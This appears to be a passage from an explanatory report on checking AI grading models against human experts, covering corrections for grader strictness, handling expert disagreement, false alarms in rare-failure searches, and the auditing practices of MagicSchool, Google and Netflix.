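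Evaluators can add terms to the regression for the length of an output or the difficulty of a question. When several people grade, the regression estimates each person's strictness as well as the average for human graders. It also pulls the estimate for someone who graded only a few outputs towards that average, so a few odd scores have less effect. Each estimate comes with a range of plausible values.

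The regression can also show why graders disagree. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, agreement between graders was below the level expected by chance. It rose substantially once the researchers removed each grader's average leniency, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. An evaluator can correct those differences by shifting each grader's scores. To reduce random disagreement, an evaluator would need a clearer rubric or repeated grading.

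All of these examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without showing how well it works on real evaluations. The regression also can't be used to determine whether the judge or the experts are right. If the experts favour long reports for no good reason, a judge that doesn't will appear biased against long reports.

### When experts disagree

All these corrections treat the experts' verdicts as correct. Lee and colleagues assume either that the experts never disagree or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. The best way to settle a disagreement depends on its cause.

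Experts sometimes disagree because the grading instructions are unclear. For example, one expert may fail a lease calculation that omits the accrual, while another treats the omission as minor. They can agree on a rule, add it to the rubric and regrade every output it affects. DataRobot's *Judging judges* describes a similar process at the software company, where staff labelled 807 outputs by hand, debated the edge cases and agreed on grading rules.

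If the rule is clear and the experts still disagree, a third expert can decide without seeing the judge's verdict. But some disagreements are differences of professional opinion, such as whether a market report is thorough enough. Forcing these into "good" or "bad" would make the labels look more certain than they are.

When experts disagree about some outputs, the evaluator can report the pass rate as a range. If two experts agree that 70 of 200 outputs pass and 100 fail, but disagree on the other 30, the pass rate is between 35% and 50%. Dropping the 30 disputed outputs would give 41%, but it would also remove the hardest cases and probably make the judge look more accurate.

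Testing a judge against experts also shows less when the experts agree poorly with each other. Im's two graders agreed poorly on whether an agent had followed company policy, so a judge that agreed equally poorly with them might be no worse than either grader.

### Looking for rare failures

Many companies use judges to search for rare, serious failures, such as harmful advice to a student. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is bad, and the judge catches every bad output but also flags 1% of the good ones. In 10,000 outputs:

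- Bad outputs flagged: 10
- Good outputs flagged: 1% of 9,990 = about 100
- Flags that are right: 10 / 110 = 9%

The judge is right on 99% of outputs, but people who review its flags will find a real problem in only one of every 11. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1% for half of the flags to be right.

The correction formula is little help here. The judge flags about 1.1% of outputs, and 1 percentage point of that is false alarms. If the measured false alarm rate is off by 0.1 percentage points, the estimated share of bad outputs could be zero or twice the true figure. Measuring a 1% false alarm rate that precisely takes about 38,000 labelled good outputs.

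Failures the judge misses are also hard to find. If an expert checks 300 unflagged outputs and finds nothing wrong, the failure rate among all unflagged outputs could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the expert would have to check about 3,000 and find no failures.

#### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and monitors them with evaluators, each a judge that looks for one kind of failure. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's staff, describes how false alarms came to outnumber real failures. Over six months, the evaluators reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second judge couldn't confirm 94% of the reported failures.

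The team made three changes to 21 evaluators:

- **Unanimous verdicts:** most evaluators now run the same judge three to five times and raise a flag only if every run fails the output. They stop at the first pass, which keeps the cost low.
- **Different judges:** the team chose the model that worked best for each evaluator.
- **Softer rubrics:** many rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the whole response. The old test for excessive praise, for example, was triggered by three praising phrases, even in specific and useful feedback.

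On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so the share that were correct rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. To check that the evaluators hadn't become too lenient, the team also wrote 570 cases with severe, obvious failures, and the new versions caught all of them.

These results probably overstate the improvement. The team compared settings on the same test cases it used for the final figures. It also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but checked all the new ones by hand. The team made the three changes together, so the figures don't show which helped most.

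It is also unclear how many moderate failures the new evaluators miss. Requiring all five runs to agree makes misses more likely. If each run had an independent 90% chance of catching a borderline failure, all five would catch it only 59% of the time. Repeated runs of one judge usually make similar errors, so the real loss may be smaller. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk because their evaluators only help staff decide what to improve, and other systems protect students in real time. They say the unanimity rule would be wrong for a system that has to stop harmful messages.

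### Repeating the checks

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing model judges. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- Grade the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that allows for chance agreement.
- Use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by having at least two different models grade the same output.

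The comparison with experts is the most important part. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that correcting for chance lowered the judges' agreement by 33 to 41 points on MT-Bench. Like Im, they found that highly repeatable judges can still be biased.

Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. Growing disagreement between two judges is a useful warning, but continued agreement is only weak evidence that their grading is still sound, because models share many errors. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose verdicts are highly correlated. Measuring each judge's errors can also help more than adding judges. AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, did this with five human-labelled datasets, and its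 *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports a maximum error of 1.2%, half that of the best panel of 14 models.

Netflix uses a judge to check AI-written sentences that explain why it recommends a film or series, and it keeps people involved permanently. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a report on a Netflix blog post, people regrade about 300 outputs a week. If the judge's verdicts have drifted from theirs, Netflix adjusts the judge, and a person approves any change to the rubric before it takes effect. If the judge normally agrees with people 90% of the time, a sample of 300 has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so a fall to 80% would show up quickly but a fall to 88% would not.

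Weekly checks can come too late when somebody replaces the judge. After a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff spent time confirming that the products hadn't changed. A team can catch such a shift before switching by running the new judge on the stored expert-graded outputs. The existing labels still apply because the outputs are the same, but a new agent needs new labels because it may make mistakes that the old sample doesn't contain.
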